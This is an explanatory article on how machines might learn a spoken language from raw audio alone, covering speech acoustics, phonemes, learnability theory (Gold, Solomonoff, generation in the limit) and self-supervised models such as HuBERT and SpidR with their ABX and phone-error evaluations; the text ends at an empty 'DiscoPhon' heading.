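# Discovering the structure of human language from raw sound without knowing phonemes or grammar

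## The question, the signal and the learner

Zero-resource speech processing is the study of how much of a spoken language a learner can work out from recordings alone, without resources such as transcripts, a dictionary, a list of sounds or a description of the grammar. Since 2015 the field has organised much of its work around a series of public competitions, the Zero Resource Speech Challenge. *Self-supervised language learning from raw audio* (Dunbar, Hamilakis and Dupoux, 2022) describes how the series divided the goal into four tasks: finding a language's basic sound units, finding recurring spoken words and phrases, regenerating speech from discovered units, and modelling spoken language as a whole. The interest is partly scientific, since infants do something like this in their first years and nobody knows quite how, and partly practical. *DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout and colleagues,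 2026) starts from a linguist who arrives in a new community and must first establish its consonants and vowels, at a time when half the world's languages risk disappearing by the end of the century.

In the strictest version of the question, the learner is a recordings-only learner. It has a very large archive of recordings in one human language, but no video, text, translations or speakers to question. A neural network trained only on audio files is in this position, as would be an alien who had stored decades of one country's radio.

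The learner has plenty of sound but no indication of which parts matter, or even which noises belong to the language. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (Kamper, 2026) used 960 hours of English audiobooks, which contain about 33 million speech sounds and 9.4 million words. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) describes a simulation by Lavechin and colleagues in which 3,200 hours stood for the speech a child hears up to the age of three. A single radio station broadcasting speech around the clock puts out 8,760 hours a year. Tongue clicks show why it is hard to tell which noises belong to the language, since they are speech sounds in some languages but not in many others (Dupoux, 2018, *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence*).

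### One second of speech

*Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) analyzes a telephone recording of a young American woman saying "she just had a baby". A microphone measures only the changing air pressure, and telephone audio stores 8,000 of these measurements per second, so the 1.059-second phrase becomes about 8,500 numbers. Some features of the speech are visible directly in these numbers. During a vowel, the vocal folds open and close regularly, so the wave repeats. In the last vowel of "baby", it repeats ten times in 38.75 milliseconds, which gives a pitch of about 258 cycles per second (Hz). The "sh" of "she" appears as irregular noise.

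A spectrogram shows more. It is a picture of how much energy each frequency band carries at each moment. Software makes one by cutting the wave into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and measuring the energy at each frequency in each slice. It then sets the slices side by side, with time running left to right, frequency increasing upward and darker points marking more energy. The inner ear performs a similar analysis. Vowels show up as dark horizontal bars, called formants, at the frequencies that the mouth and throat amplify. The lowest two bars provide much of the information needed to identify the vowel. They lie near 930 and 1,860 Hz in "had" and at 540 and 2,581 Hz in "she".

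The spectrogram of this five-word phrase does not divide into five pieces. It has near-silences at the two b's of "baby", where the lips close completely, but only the first b starts a word. The Psychonomic Society's *It's not what you say, it's how you say it* shows with a spectrogram of four English words that silences do not line up with word breaks. Listeners who know the language hear breaks between words even where the sound has none.

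Neighbouring sounds also overlap, because the tongue and lips keep some of the shape of the last sound while they prepare the next. The vowel in "day", "say" and "way" starts from three different mouth positions, and *Finding, visualizing, and quantifying latent structure across diverse animal vocal repertoires* attributes much of the variation within a single speech sound to this overlap. Some sounds change or disappear. The woman on the telephone drops the t of "just" and shortens the d of "had" to a quick tap of the tongue. In another telephone phrase that Jurafsky and Martin transcribe, "they're kind of in between right now", the speaker ends "in" with an m in anticipation of the b that follows and moves the v of "of" to the start of the next syllable, which becomes "vim".

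Formants depend on the size and shape of the vocal tract, so children's are higher than adults' and women's are higher than men's on average. Hillenbrand, Getty and colleagues (1994), in *Acoustic characteristics of American English vowels*, recorded 50 men, 50 women and 50 children saying the same syllables to measure the formants. English speakers hear the same vowel in "she" and "tea", but its first formant is at 540 Hz in the "she" of the telephone phrase and at 268 Hz in Jurafsky and Martin's illustration of "tea". Even one person's speech varies. In Räsänen's example, a mother sounds different when she is tired or excited, and different again when she turns from her child to her own mother. Every room also adds its own echoes and noise. With this much variation, a learner that searched the archive for exact repeats would find none. Speech scientists call this problem the lack of invariance.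 *Modelling representations in speech normalization of prosodic cues* reports that they have found no acoustic cue for vowels that holds across all speakers.

### Sounds, words, grammar and meaning

A *phone* is a speech sound as a speaker physically produces it, such as the t at the start of "tea". A *phoneme* is a class of phones that a language treats as one sound, and swapping one phoneme for another can change a word. English "pill" and "kill" differ in one sound and are different words, and eCampusOntario's *Contrastive distribution and minimal pairs* explains that one such pair is enough to prove that p and k are separate phonemes. *Allophones* are the variant phones that belong to the same phoneme. Most Americans use a plain t in "tea" and a quick tap in the middle of "lotus", but using a plain t in "lotus", as many people in Britain do, doesn't change the word.

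Languages differ in which sound differences distinguish words. English treats the first sounds of "thin" and "sin" as different phonemes, while some languages, as *Domain Generalization for Language-Independent Automatic Speech Recognition* notes, accept both as pronunciations of one phoneme. The acoustic difference is present in the recordings either way, but nobody can tell from a spectrogram whether it separates words. A linguist who is unsure can ask a speaker whether "beige" with a final "sh" could be a different word from "beige", but a learner that has only recordings can't ask anyone. It also faces what Dupoux calls the bootstrapping problem. Pairs of words define the phonemes, but listeners recognise words by their phonemes, so learning either seems to require knowing the other first.

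A *morpheme* is the smallest piece of a language that carries meaning or grammatical function. For example, "groaned" has two, "groan" and the past-tense "-ed". A *word* is a unit that can stand on its own and combine with others, such as "staircase", though Kamper warns that linguists dispute this concept and that it does not apply neatly across languages. Many Chinese words are a single syllable, whereas a Turkish word can be a long string of stem and endings. *Grammar* is the system by which a language combines morphemes and words into sentences. It allows "the staircase groaned" but not "groaned staircase the", and it determines whether "bit" is a noun meaning a small piece or the past tense of "bite". *Meaning* is what an expression conveys; "baby" conveys a very young child. Part of meaning is *grounding*, the link between an expression and things outside the language, such as between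 "baby" and actual babies.

### Learning by prediction

Most current attempts rely on self-supervised learning, in which a model trains on data without human labels. Training hides part of the input, has the model predict it, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. For speech, the hidden part is often the sound that comes next. One method that Räsänen reviews predicts the next slice of the spectrogram, which requires the model to capture every acoustic detail. Another method avoids this by having the model pick the true continuation from among decoys taken from elsewhere in the recordings, so the model can ignore details that don't help it choose. Researchers don't specify phonemes or words in either method. They hope the model will learn these units, since knowing which sounds and which words tend to follow one another improves prediction.

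A *language model* assigns a probability to each possible next unit, given the units so far, written P(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}). After "the staircase", a good model of English gives "groaned" a small probability and "the" almost none. Researchers score a model on unseen material by adding up −log₂ P bits for each unit, where P is the probability the model gave that unit. A unit given a probability of one in eight adds three bits, and a certain one adds none. In Kamper's example, if the word after "New" is always "York", then "York" adds no bits. He also shows that under a perfect model the total is the same whether the units are phones, syllables or words. Real models are not perfect, and with neural networks of about 20 million parameters he measured 28.07 bits per second of speech for words and 29.56 for phones. His units came from transcripts, though, which a learner with only recordings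 does not have.

Familiar chatbots are language models of text. In *Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models*, de Heer Kloots, Boersma and Zuidema (2025) point out that writing has already cut the continuous stream of speech into discrete pieces. It also discards features of speech, such as the melody that tells a listener whether "Do you like coffee or tea?" calls for a yes-or-no answer or a choice between the two. A *speech-only language model* has to find these pieces itself in the audio. In the simulation by Lavechin and colleagues, a self-supervised model first turned the audio into internal states, and a clustering program replaced each state with the number of its nearest cluster. A language model then learned to predict the next number.

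### Four different achievements

The claim that a system has "learned a language from audio" can mean four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A system may *hold information* about a structure in its internal states. Researchers test for this with probes, which are simple classifiers or measures applied to those states. The standard probe for phonemes is the ABX test. The tester plays the model "bat" (A), "bit" (B) and a different recording of "bat" (X), and the model succeeds if its internal state for X is closer to A than to B. Guessing gives 50 percent. Success means that the difference between the two vowels can be recovered from the model, but not that the model puts them in separate categories, because the tester already knew the phonemes and supplied the pair.

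*Dividing speech into the right discrete categories* is harder. The test compares the system's own units with a linguist's transcription and counts the sounds the system confuses, misses or invents. Poli and colleagues ran both tests on models that had first trained on other languages and then received ten hours of each new one. The model with the best ABX score got about 5 percent of comparisons wrong. When Poli and colleagues limited that model to exactly one unit per phoneme and gave it the correct number of phonemes, it made about 137 errors for every 100 phonemes in the transcription. The rate can exceed 100 percent because invented sounds count as errors. Linguists struggle to say how many phonemes a language has, so a mismatch with the transcription is not always an error in the model's units.

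A system may also *produce well-formed new speech*. Direct evidence would be utterances that are not in the archive but that native listeners accept as possible sentences. The utterances must be new because a program that replayed old recordings would satisfy any listener. Preference tests give indirect evidence. For example, a model is given recordings of "camp" and the invented "pamp", and the tester checks which one it assigns a higher probability. This is an easier test, because ranking two candidates requires less than producing one.

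The remaining achievement is *knowing what the speech means*. Strong evidence has to connect the speech to something outside the recordings. For example, the system might choose the picture that fits a sentence, carry out a spoken request, or translate into a language the tester understands. Word patterns provide weaker evidence. Dupoux notes that programs can derive an approximate representation of word meanings purely from which words occur together, and that the results agree surprisingly well with human judgments of which words are similar. But a learner might place "baby" close to "child" and far from "staircase" without being able to pick out a baby. Fluent speech isn't strong evidence either, since a system can continue a sentence acceptably using these patterns alone.

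### What the learner starts with

The recordings-only learner knows no English, phonemes or grammar, but it still has inductive biases, meaning anything that makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. The spectrogram usually used in machine learning has finer resolution at low frequencies because human hearing does. Analysing the recording in 25-millisecond slices relies on speech holding roughly steady for that long. An engineer who asks for 256 clusters is guessing how many kinds of sound to expect. Modellers of infants often treat the ear's frequency analysis as hard-wired, and some add an innate tendency to split speech into syllable-like chunks by loudness.

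A learner's built-in preferences need not be about language. de Heer Kloots and colleagues cite experiments in which models first trained on music or everyday noises handled foreign speech sounds more like human listeners than models trained only on speech did. But a learner must have some preferences, because a finite set of recordings is compatible with infinitely many languages, and only prior preferences can choose among them. Dupoux argues that learning algorithms work because they contain a model of the shape of their data, and that they tend to fail when the data have another shape. So a system that succeeds "without knowing phonemes or grammar" has done without knowledge of a particular language, but we still need to ask which built-in preferences made its success possible.

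Three learners recur in discussions of the problem, a human infant, a machine and an alien, and they differ in what they have besides sound. An infant has a human ear and brain, can see what people are talking about, and has caregivers who look, touch and answer. A machine has the biases its engineers built in and whatever data they give it, which may be only recordings. An alien has its own body, senses and history, so its hearing might not divide sound as a human ear does, and it might lack everyday human concepts such as a staircase.

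## Why no learner can start from nothing

A finite set of recordings is consistent with infinitely many languages, so a learner that has only recordings must start out favoring some languages over others. People have discussed this problem of induction since Aristotle, as Dupoux notes, and no solution works in every case. Mathematicians have formalized the problem for language since the 1960s, and their theorems show that how much a learner must assume depends heavily on how success is defined.

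### What a bias is

Gordon and desJardins start from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias and divide biases into two types. A *representational* bias limits which hypotheses a learner can consider, as when a model allows at most 50 phonemes. A *procedural* bias affects the order in which the learner tries hypotheses, or how strongly it prefers one to another, as when a model allows any number of phonemes but tries small inventories first.

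In a lecture note, Riddle (1999) defines the bias of a learning algorithm more exactly, as any minimal set of assertions from which, together with the training examples, the algorithm's output for every new case follows logically. The bias is the missing premise that would make the learner's generalization a valid deduction. If a child who has heard "groan, groaned" and "walk, walked" gives "blicked" as the past tense of the invented verb "blick", the missing premise is that new verbs form their past tense as the familiar ones do.

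Knowing facts about a language is different from having a bias. A learner can find out from recordings or a dictionary that "staircase" is an English word, but it can't use that fact to draw conclusions about words it has not met. The premise that new verbs form the past tense with "-ed" does allow such conclusions, though they are sometimes wrong (the past tense of "go" is "went"). A learner's bias need not be written down anywhere. Cutting a spectrogram into 25-millisecond slices, for example, assumes that the sound changes little within each slice, though no line of code states this.

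### One sample, many grammars

Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, reproduces a sample of eight strings from the computer scientist Jerome Feldman: b, bb, aa, aba, baba, abba, bbaba and aabb. Feldman inferred a small grammar that works like a switch. Each a flips the switch, and a string may end only when the switch is back where it started, so the grammar generates the strings with an even number of a's. Other rules fit the sample equally well, and they disagree about new strings:

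| Rule that fits all eight strings | aab | aaaa | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even number of a's | yes | yes | no |
| Either no a's or exactly two | yes | no | no |
| Any string of a's and b's | yes | yes | yes |
| Only these eight strings | no | no | no |

Hearing "aaaa" next would eliminate two of the four rules. Infinitely many other rules would still fit, because anyone can make a new one by adding an exception for a string that nobody has heard yet. Horning concludes that no finite sample can prove any particular grammar correct.

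Even an infinite sample leaves some ambiguities unresolved. In *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, Johnson (2004) compares a grammar that adds two a's at the end of a string with one that adds an a on each side. Both generate exactly aa, aaaa, aaaaaa and so on, but they group the four-letter string differently, as (aa)aa and a(aa)a. In real languages, grouping can change meaning, as in "old men and women", where "old" can go with "men" or with "men and women".

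### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert proved one of the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that even a clever learning method needs a bias. Suppose a "language" is any set of the eight three-letter strings of a's and b's, and a teacher reveals whether each of six strings belongs to it. Four languages still fit, because each of the other two strings may or may not belong. If all four are equally likely, every learner gets one of the two strings right on average. Wolpert proved more generally that, averaged with equal weight over all possible targets, every learning method has the same expected error on cases outside its training data. A method that beats chance on some targets therefore does worse than chance on others.

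Some methods can still work better than others in practice, because almost all the targets in the theorem's average have no pattern. For example, there are 1,024 ten-letter strings of a and b. If a language is any set of these strings, listing which ones belong to it takes 1,024 bits. Computer programs of 1,000 bits or fewer can specify fewer than one in eight million of these languages. For nearly all the rest, speakers would have to memorise something close to the full list. A learner that favours patterns does worse on those languages, but nobody speaks them. The theorem also does not imply that the learner's bias must be specific to language. If human languages have simple rules, a general preference for simple rules may be enough.

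### Gold's theorem

The best-known negative result specifically about language comes from E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). Gold treats a language as a set of sentences and gives the learner a class of possible languages, one of which is the target. The learner then receives sentences from the target one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, and every sentence in the target appears at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses a language. It has *identified the language in the limit* if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes, even if the learner can't tell that this has happened. A class is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in it, whatever the order of the sentences.

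The learner gets only positive examples, so nobody tells it when a string is not a sentence. Gold's motivation was the claim that infants learn this way, which *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes as contentious, citing psycholinguists on both sides. There is little to dispute when the learner has only recordings, because even if a radio archive includes someone correcting a child's grammar, the learner cannot recognise this as a correction.

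Suppose the class of possible languages contains L₁ = {a}, L₂ = {a, aa}, L₃ = {a, aa, aaa} and so on, together with L∞, the language of all strings of a's. A learner that always guesses the smallest language that fits the strings it has seen will succeed on every finite language, but if the target is L∞, longer strings keep arriving and it revises its guess forever. A learner that guesses L∞ from the start will never discover its mistake if the target is L₃, because every string in L₃ is also in L∞.

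No learner can identify both L∞, the language of all strings of a's, and every finite language Lₙ, which contains the strings of one to n a's. Suppose an opponent knows how the learner operates and presents "a" repeatedly until the learner guesses L₁. The learner must eventually do so to succeed on L₁, since endless repetition of "a" is a legitimate presentation of that language. The opponent then alternates "a" and "aa" until the learner guesses L₂, cycles through "a", "aa" and "aaa" until it guesses L₃, and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the next guess, the opponent stays at that stage forever, and the learner fails on a finite language. Otherwise, the opponent eventually presents every string of a's, which is a legitimate presentation of L∞, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on L∞.

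Without L∞ in the class, the cautious learner would succeed. The bold learner could succeed on the full class if someone labelled non-sentences. It would guess L∞ until it met a string marked as wrong, then switch to the smallest language that fits. With positive examples alone, a learner that has guessed too large a language never meets a counterexample. In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes avoid this problem. Each language in the class must have a finite set of sentences that no smaller language in the class fully contains. L∞ has no such set, because any finite collection of strings of a's fits inside some Lₙ.

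The regular languages, which machines with a fixed amount of memory can generate, include this whole family, so they are not learnable in Gold's sense either. But Johnson shows that cognitive scientists have often misread the theorem. It applies to classes of languages, and the complexity of any single language is irrelevant. A class containing one language is trivially learnable, however intricate the language, because the learner can always guess that language. An infinite class is just as easy if no two of its languages share a sentence. The proof also covers every possible learner, including those with poor memories and those that prefer general or simple hypotheses. In Gordon and desJardins's terms, a procedural bias does not help against Gold's opponent, but a representational bias can, because it removes languages from the class in advance.

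### Which premises fit human language

Gold's proof is sound, so its relevance depends on its premises. One premise is that the learner must cope with every order of presentation, "no matter how bizarre or misleading", as *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* puts it. Chater and Vitányi's 2007 article *'Ideal learning' of natural language* explains what this excludes. Someone who has heard "went" countless times and never "goed" can reasonably conclude that "goed" is not English. Under Gold's rules that conclusion is unsafe, because an opponent who chooses the order might hold "goed" back until after the billionth "went". The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children get a form of correction when a sentence they expect never comes. Johnson replies that Gold's proof already covers learners that use this evidence. He is right about Gold's setting, but Prinz's idea is persuasive again if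 the learner hears ordinary conversation rather than sentences ordered by an opponent.

The demand for exact identification is too strict for people. Chater and Vitányi point out that two native speakers who differ over one rule disagree about all the sentences that involve it, which are infinitely many. By Gold's standard, neither has learned the other's language. But relaxing this demand alone does not help much. Chater and Vitányi acknowledge that Partha Niyogi extended the negative results to learners that need only be approximately right with high probability.

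In another respect, Gold's criterion is too lenient, because it sets no deadline. Children learn a language within a few years, after about 4,280,000 sentences by an estimate that Johnson cites. With any fixed deadline, no learner could be sure of telling apart even two overlapping languages, because an opponent could present only sentences that belong to both until the deadline passed. Johnson concludes that neither learnability in Gold's sense nor learnability by children implies the other. He compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetical truth, which causes no trouble for actual calculators.

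### Probabilities turn silence into evidence

Gold's languages are sets of sentences, with no information about how common each sentence is. Horning gave grammars probabilities, so that they also predict how often each sentence occurs. Suppose speakers of L∞ say "a" half the time, "aa" a quarter of the time, "aaa" an eighth of the time, and so on. The probability that 20 independent sentences include none longer than "aa" is (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. For 100 sentences, it is about 3 in 10 trillion. Speakers of L₂ never say anything longer than "aa", so a learner that hears such a sample has good reason to prefer L₂, although every sentence in it also fits L∞.

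Horning's procedure gives every candidate grammar an initial probability, multiplies it by the probability that the grammar assigns to the sample, and chooses the grammar with the highest result. He showed that, for context-free grammars with probabilities, such a learner eventually settles on a correct grammar with a probability approaching one. (Context-free grammars, which Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1950s, can put one phrase inside another without limit.) *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* extends the approach to any listable family of languages in which a computer can decide whether a string belongs to a given language. For each language and each string, the learner must be able to calculate a minimum frequency with which speakers would use that string. Otherwise it can't tell how large a sample must be before a string's absence counts as evidence that the string isn't in the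 language.

Both results assume that speakers choose each sentence independently. Chater and Vitányi object that real sentences depend heavily on those before them, and that articles in a journal depend on earlier articles. Horning warned that natural languages are far richer than his grammars, and that meaning, which he left out, complicates learning but may also help.

### Preferring short descriptions

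Horning noticed that choosing the most probable grammar can amount to choosing the most efficient encoding of the data. Chater and Vitányi develop this idea into a learner that doesn't assume sentences are independent of one another and doesn't need a list of possible grammars. They write the learner's input as a string of 0s and 1s and assume that a computer program fed with random coin flips produced it. The learner considers every program that could have produced the input so far and gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so the shortest programs have the most weight. To predict the next bit, it compares the total weight of the programs that output 0 next with the total weight of those that output 1.

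Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this learner's prediction errors shrink toward zero. Suppose the shortest program that implements the true process μ is K(μ) bits long. The expected squared difference between the learner's probability for the next bit and the true probability, summed over every position in an infinite input, is at most (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), or about 0.35 × K(μ). If it took a million bits to describe everything that shapes the speech, this total would be at most about 350,000. At most about 35 million positions could then have an expected squared error of 0.01 or more, which corresponds to a probability that is off by 0.1.

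The proof works because the true process is itself one of the programs in the mixture, with a weight of at least 2^(−K(μ)). The probability the learner assigns to the input is therefore never lower than the true process's by more than a factor of 2^(K(μ)). Every systematic mistake lowers the learner's probability relative to the true process's, so mistakes cannot continue at a steady rate. Chater and Vitányi apply the same reasoning to grammar. Over an unlimited body of text without errors, the total probability the learner assigns to ungrammatical next words is finite. If it speaks by sampling from its own predictions, its speech eventually becomes indistinguishable from other speakers'.

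Dupoux objects that most learnability proofs give the learner error-free symbols, such as phonemes, which an infant doesn't have. The objection doesn't apply to Solomonoff's theorem, which needs only a string of bits, such as a digital recording. The theorem therefore covers raw audio, as long as speakers, rooms and microphones together behave like a program with random input. But K(μ) then has to cover voices, echoes and everything people talk about, so the theorem allows far more error. It also guarantees only predictions. Chater and Vitányi note that their learner does not output a theory of the language, and nothing in the proof implies that the learner contains units corresponding to phonemes or nouns.

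No machine can carry out the method exactly, because the weighted sum over all programs is uncomputable. Researchers can approximate it, but Chater and Vitányi leave open whether approximations keep most of its power or very little. They also say that the guarantee assumes unlimited data and that they have not shown that children learn this way.

### Producing sentences without knowing the language

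Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's opponent but changed the learner's task. The opponent picks a language from a possibly infinite list of candidates, each containing infinitely many sentences, and reveals that language's sentences in any order. The learner need not identify the language, but at each step it must produce a sentence from it that the opponent has not yet shown. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds, from some point on, for every list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

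One of their examples uses whole numbers in place of sentences. The candidate languages are all the endless sequences that go up in equal steps, whether they start at a particular number or run forever in both directions. Suppose the opponent shows 3 and 7. The language might be all the odd numbers, every whole number, or a sequence that starts at −5 and goes up in fours. Every candidate that contains 3 and 7 also contains 11, so the learner can safely say 11, then 15, then 19. But the learner cannot identify the sequence, because the opponent can keep extending it downwards, using the same trick as with the strings of a's.

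The general algorithm goes through the candidate languages in order, considering one more at each step. It discards any that lack a sentence the opponent has shown, then keeps only the survivors that lie entirely inside every earlier survivor. These form a nest, each inside the one before, and the learner takes its sentences from the innermost. The true language eventually joins the nest for good, because every earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of it will at some point lack a sentence the opponent shows. Once the true language has joined for good, the innermost candidate is either the true language or a part of it, so the learner's sentences are valid, although it never knows which candidate is the true one.

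A machine that meets this criterion may produce fluent new speech and still have learned only part of the language. A learner of English could meet it by saying only "the cat slept", "the cat slept and slept" and so on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this narrowing to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a small range of outputs. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves that, for most lists of candidate languages, no generator in a broad family that includes next-word predictors can both avoid invalid sentences and cover the whole language. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) requires only that the mix of sentence types in the output reflect the mix in the examples. A learner can meet this weaker requirement for every numbered list of candidates, under a minor extra assumption.

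Two later papers bring the theory closer to real speech. The opponent in *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) may insert a finite number of invalid strings, which makes little difference for numbered lists of languages. In real speech, however, mishearings and slips of the tongue never stop. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* deals with memory. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm uses every sentence shown so far, but human learners have no external storage and language models run within fixed memory budgets.

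### Must the bias be about language?

Even this algorithm assumes that the true language is on its list and that it can check whether any string belongs to any candidate. Like the preference for short programs, these assumptions involve no nouns, verbs or phonemes. Chater and Vitányi's learner could predict weather records just as well. So with unlimited data and computation, learning to predict a language does not require a bias specific to language. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) argue that general principles may also explain how people learn particular constructions that linguists have considered hard to learn from examples.

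The answer may differ when data is limited, and Chater and Vitányi's framework gives a rough measure of how much a language-specific bias helps. The length of a description depends on the language used to write it, so a learner whose internal code suits human grammar starts ahead by roughly the number of bits another learner would need to describe that code. They estimate this advantage at hundreds, or at most thousands, of bits for simple grammar formalisms, and at far more for the elaborate theory Chomsky proposed in 1981. Enough data cancels any such advantage. Whether a learner has enough depends on the size of its archive and on how well a computable method uses it, and researchers have to settle that by experiment.

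The form of the bias matters too. A learner that rules out some languages in advance can escape Gold's opponent, but if it rules out the real one, more recordings can't correct the mistake. Chater and Vitányi's learner only ranks the possibilities, so it can recover from a bad ranking by hearing more speech. An alien whose expectations about language came from its own species would need to rank languages in this way, without ruling any out.

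## Finding the sounds that a language distinguishes

Programs are good at cutting recordings into short pieces and grouping the pieces that sound alike. These groups are not phonemes, because whether two sounds belong to one phoneme also depends on how the language uses them.

### One p or two

English speakers say the p of "pill" with a puff of air, called *aspiration*, and their vocal folds don't start vibrating until tens of milliseconds after the lips open. In "spill" there is no puff, and the vibration starts almost at once. No two English words differ only in this way, so the aspirated and plain p are allophones, or variants, of one phoneme. Thai speakers use the same difference to distinguish words: *pàa*, with a plain p, means "forest", and *phàa*, with an aspirated p, means "to split". Poli and colleagues accordingly list two p's for Thai and one for English in *DiscoPhon*.

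A program that clusters sounds by similarity would find an aspirated group and a plain group in both archives, which is right for Thai and wrong for English. In English it would probably also group the plain p of "spill" with the b of "bill" instead of the p of "pill". Speakers barely vibrate their vocal folds during a b at the start of a word, so it sounds much like a plain p. If an editor cuts the s off a recording of "spill", listeners tend to hear "bill".

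The contexts in which sounds occur are better evidence. In English, the aspirated p occurs at the start of a word and the plain p after s, so the neighbouring sounds predict which one a speaker will use. In Thai, both occur at the start of words before the same vowels, so the neighbouring sounds don't predict which one is used. A learner with only recordings can collect this evidence by counting how often each sound occurs in each context. Hitczenko and Feldman (2022) argue that infants learn the contrasts of their language this way, and found that naturalistic speech contains the information they would need. According to *Kasia and Naomi in PNAS*, the University of Maryland's summary of their work, the same sound may express different categories in different contexts, as in "spill" and "bill".

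The contexts in which two sounds occur don't always show whether they belong to the same phoneme. English h never ends a syllable and the "ng" of "sing" never starts one, so they never occur in the same place, yet linguists count them as separate phonemes because they sound so different. Conversely, some people release the t at the end of "cat" audibly and others don't, so two sounds occur in the same place without changing the word.

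A learner with only recordings can't ask a speaker whether swapping two sounds changes the word, but it can compare the words that occur near each form, which is weaker evidence. *Pàa* and *phàa* will tend to occur in different conversations, while the two pronunciations of "cat" will occur in the same ones. But the learner must already have found the words to make this comparison, which is the bootstrapping problem again.

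### Predicting hidden sounds

Current models start from crude groups of similar sounds and use context to improve them. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, trained a model of this kind on 960 hours of English audiobooks, in five steps:

1. **Cluster the sound.** Software describes each short slice of sound with 39 numbers that capture the shape of its spectrum and how that shape is changing. A clustering program sorts the slices into 100 groups by similarity, and each slice gets the number of its group.
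2. **Hide parts of the recording.** A neural network takes in the raw sound as a series of frames 20 milliseconds apart. Training picks 8 percent of the frames at random and blanks out ten frames from each of those points, which hides roughly half of the recording in stretches of at least 200 milliseconds.
3. **Predict the cluster numbers.** For every hidden frame, the network gives a probability to each of the 100 cluster numbers. Training then adjusts the network to make the correct number more probable.
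4. **Recluster.** The engineers discard the old cluster numbers. They run the clustering program again, this time on the trained network's internal states, and ask for 500 groups.
5. **Repeat.** A new network trains to predict the new numbers.

To see whether the clusters were improving, Hsu and colleagues measured how much of the uncertainty about a frame's phone is removed by knowing its cluster, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). With 500 clusters, the share was 0.28 for clusters made from the spectrum, 0.64 for those made from the first network's states and 0.70 for those made from the second's. A system trained on transcripts, with 8,976 units, reached 0.81.

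A network can learn from poor labels and end up with better ones because it has to predict sounds that are hidden from it. To fill the gap in "the stairc… groaned", it needs to recognise the sounds on either side and know which sounds usually come between them. Hsu and colleagues tested this by also training networks to predict the cluster numbers of frames that were not hidden. All the networks started from the 100 crude clusters. The researchers then gave each network some transcripts and counted its errors in transcribing new speech. The word error rate was 18 percent for the network that predicted hidden frames and 96 percent for the one that predicted audible frames, because the second had only learned to imitate the clustering program.

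wav2vec 2.0, which Alexei Baevski and colleagues introduced in 2020, fills in hidden stretches without a separate clustering step. It develops its own set of codes during training, and for each hidden slice it must pick the true code from among decoys. Hsu and colleagues note that engineers have to choose the decoys carefully and add a penalty to stop the model from relying on a few codes.

*SpidR* (Poli, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict clusters, as HuBERT does, but without pausing to recluster. It trains two networks of the same design together. The "teacher" receives the whole recording, and the "student" receives it with stretches blanked out. At each of the teacher's top eight layers, every frame gets the number of the nearest of 256 reference points, and the student's matching layer predicts that number for the hidden frames. After each step, the teacher's internal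 settings move slightly toward the student's, and each reference point moves toward the teacher states nearest to it, so the clusters improve throughout a single training run.

This arrangement could fail if every frame had the same number, because the student would then predict perfectly and learn nothing. An earlier model, DinoSR, tended toward this collapse. Its student had to predict the numbers for all eight layers from its own last layer. SpidR instead matches each layer to its counterpart, which made it much more stable. SpidR also trains in 23 hours on 16 graphics processors, while HuBERT took 62 hours on 32.

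### The ABX test

*fastabx* (Poli, Chemla and Dupoux, 2025) gives the scoring rule for the ABX test. The sequences compared differ only in the middle sound, as "bag" and "beg" do. Let a and x be two recordings of "bag" and b a recording of "beg". The software lines up recordings of different lengths, then measures the distance d between the model's internal states for two recordings. A comparison scores 1 if d(a,x) is less than d(b,x), ½ if the distances are equal and 0 otherwise. The error rate is 1 minus the average score.

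For example, three recordings of a, two of b and one of x make six comparisons. Five correct answers and one tie score 5.5/6, an error rate of about 8 percent. In the within-speaker version, the same person speaks in all three recordings of a comparison. In the across-speaker version, someone else says x, so a model that mainly encodes who is speaking will do badly.

On difficult recordings of English audiobooks, the across-speaker error rate was 7.8 percent for wav2vec 2.0, 6.5 percent for HuBERT and 5.0 percent for SpidR. Errors were more common when Poli, Luthra and colleagues replaced each frame's continuous state with the number of one of 256 units, which loses distinctions that the states hold. In their overall comparison, the error rates with units were 9.3, 7.3 and 6.3 percent, respectively.

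ABX became the standard measure in the Zero Resource Speech Challenges. The winning entries in 2015 and 2017 used a clustering method that predates HuBERT. In a 2022 retrospective, Dunbar and colleagues found that the units in such systems matched pieces of a phone in a particular context better than they matched phonemes.

A low ABX error rate is compatible with that finding because the standard test holds the neighbouring sounds fixed. It compares "bag" with "beg", but never the p of "pill" with the p of "spill". A model could therefore score perfectly and still represent those two p's as different sounds.

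### Counting errors in a transcription

The stricter comparison with a linguist's transcription yields the *phone error rate*:

phone error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of phones in the correct transcription

Suppose someone says "had", which has three phones, and the model assigns a unit to each of nine frames. If we write the labels as ordinary letters, the correct sequence is h h a a a a d d d, and the model produces h f a a e a d t t. Merging repeated letters in the model's output gives h f a e a d t. This contains all three correct phones in the right order, plus four extra symbols (f, e, a second a, and t), so the error rate is 4/3, or 133 percent.

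The stray e in the middle of the vowel causes two of the four errors, because it cuts the vowel in half. A system that printed nothing would make three deletions and score 100 percent, which is better than the score of the system that found every phone. A rate above 100 percent usually means that the system switches between units too often, and the units can still carry information.

### DiscoPhon

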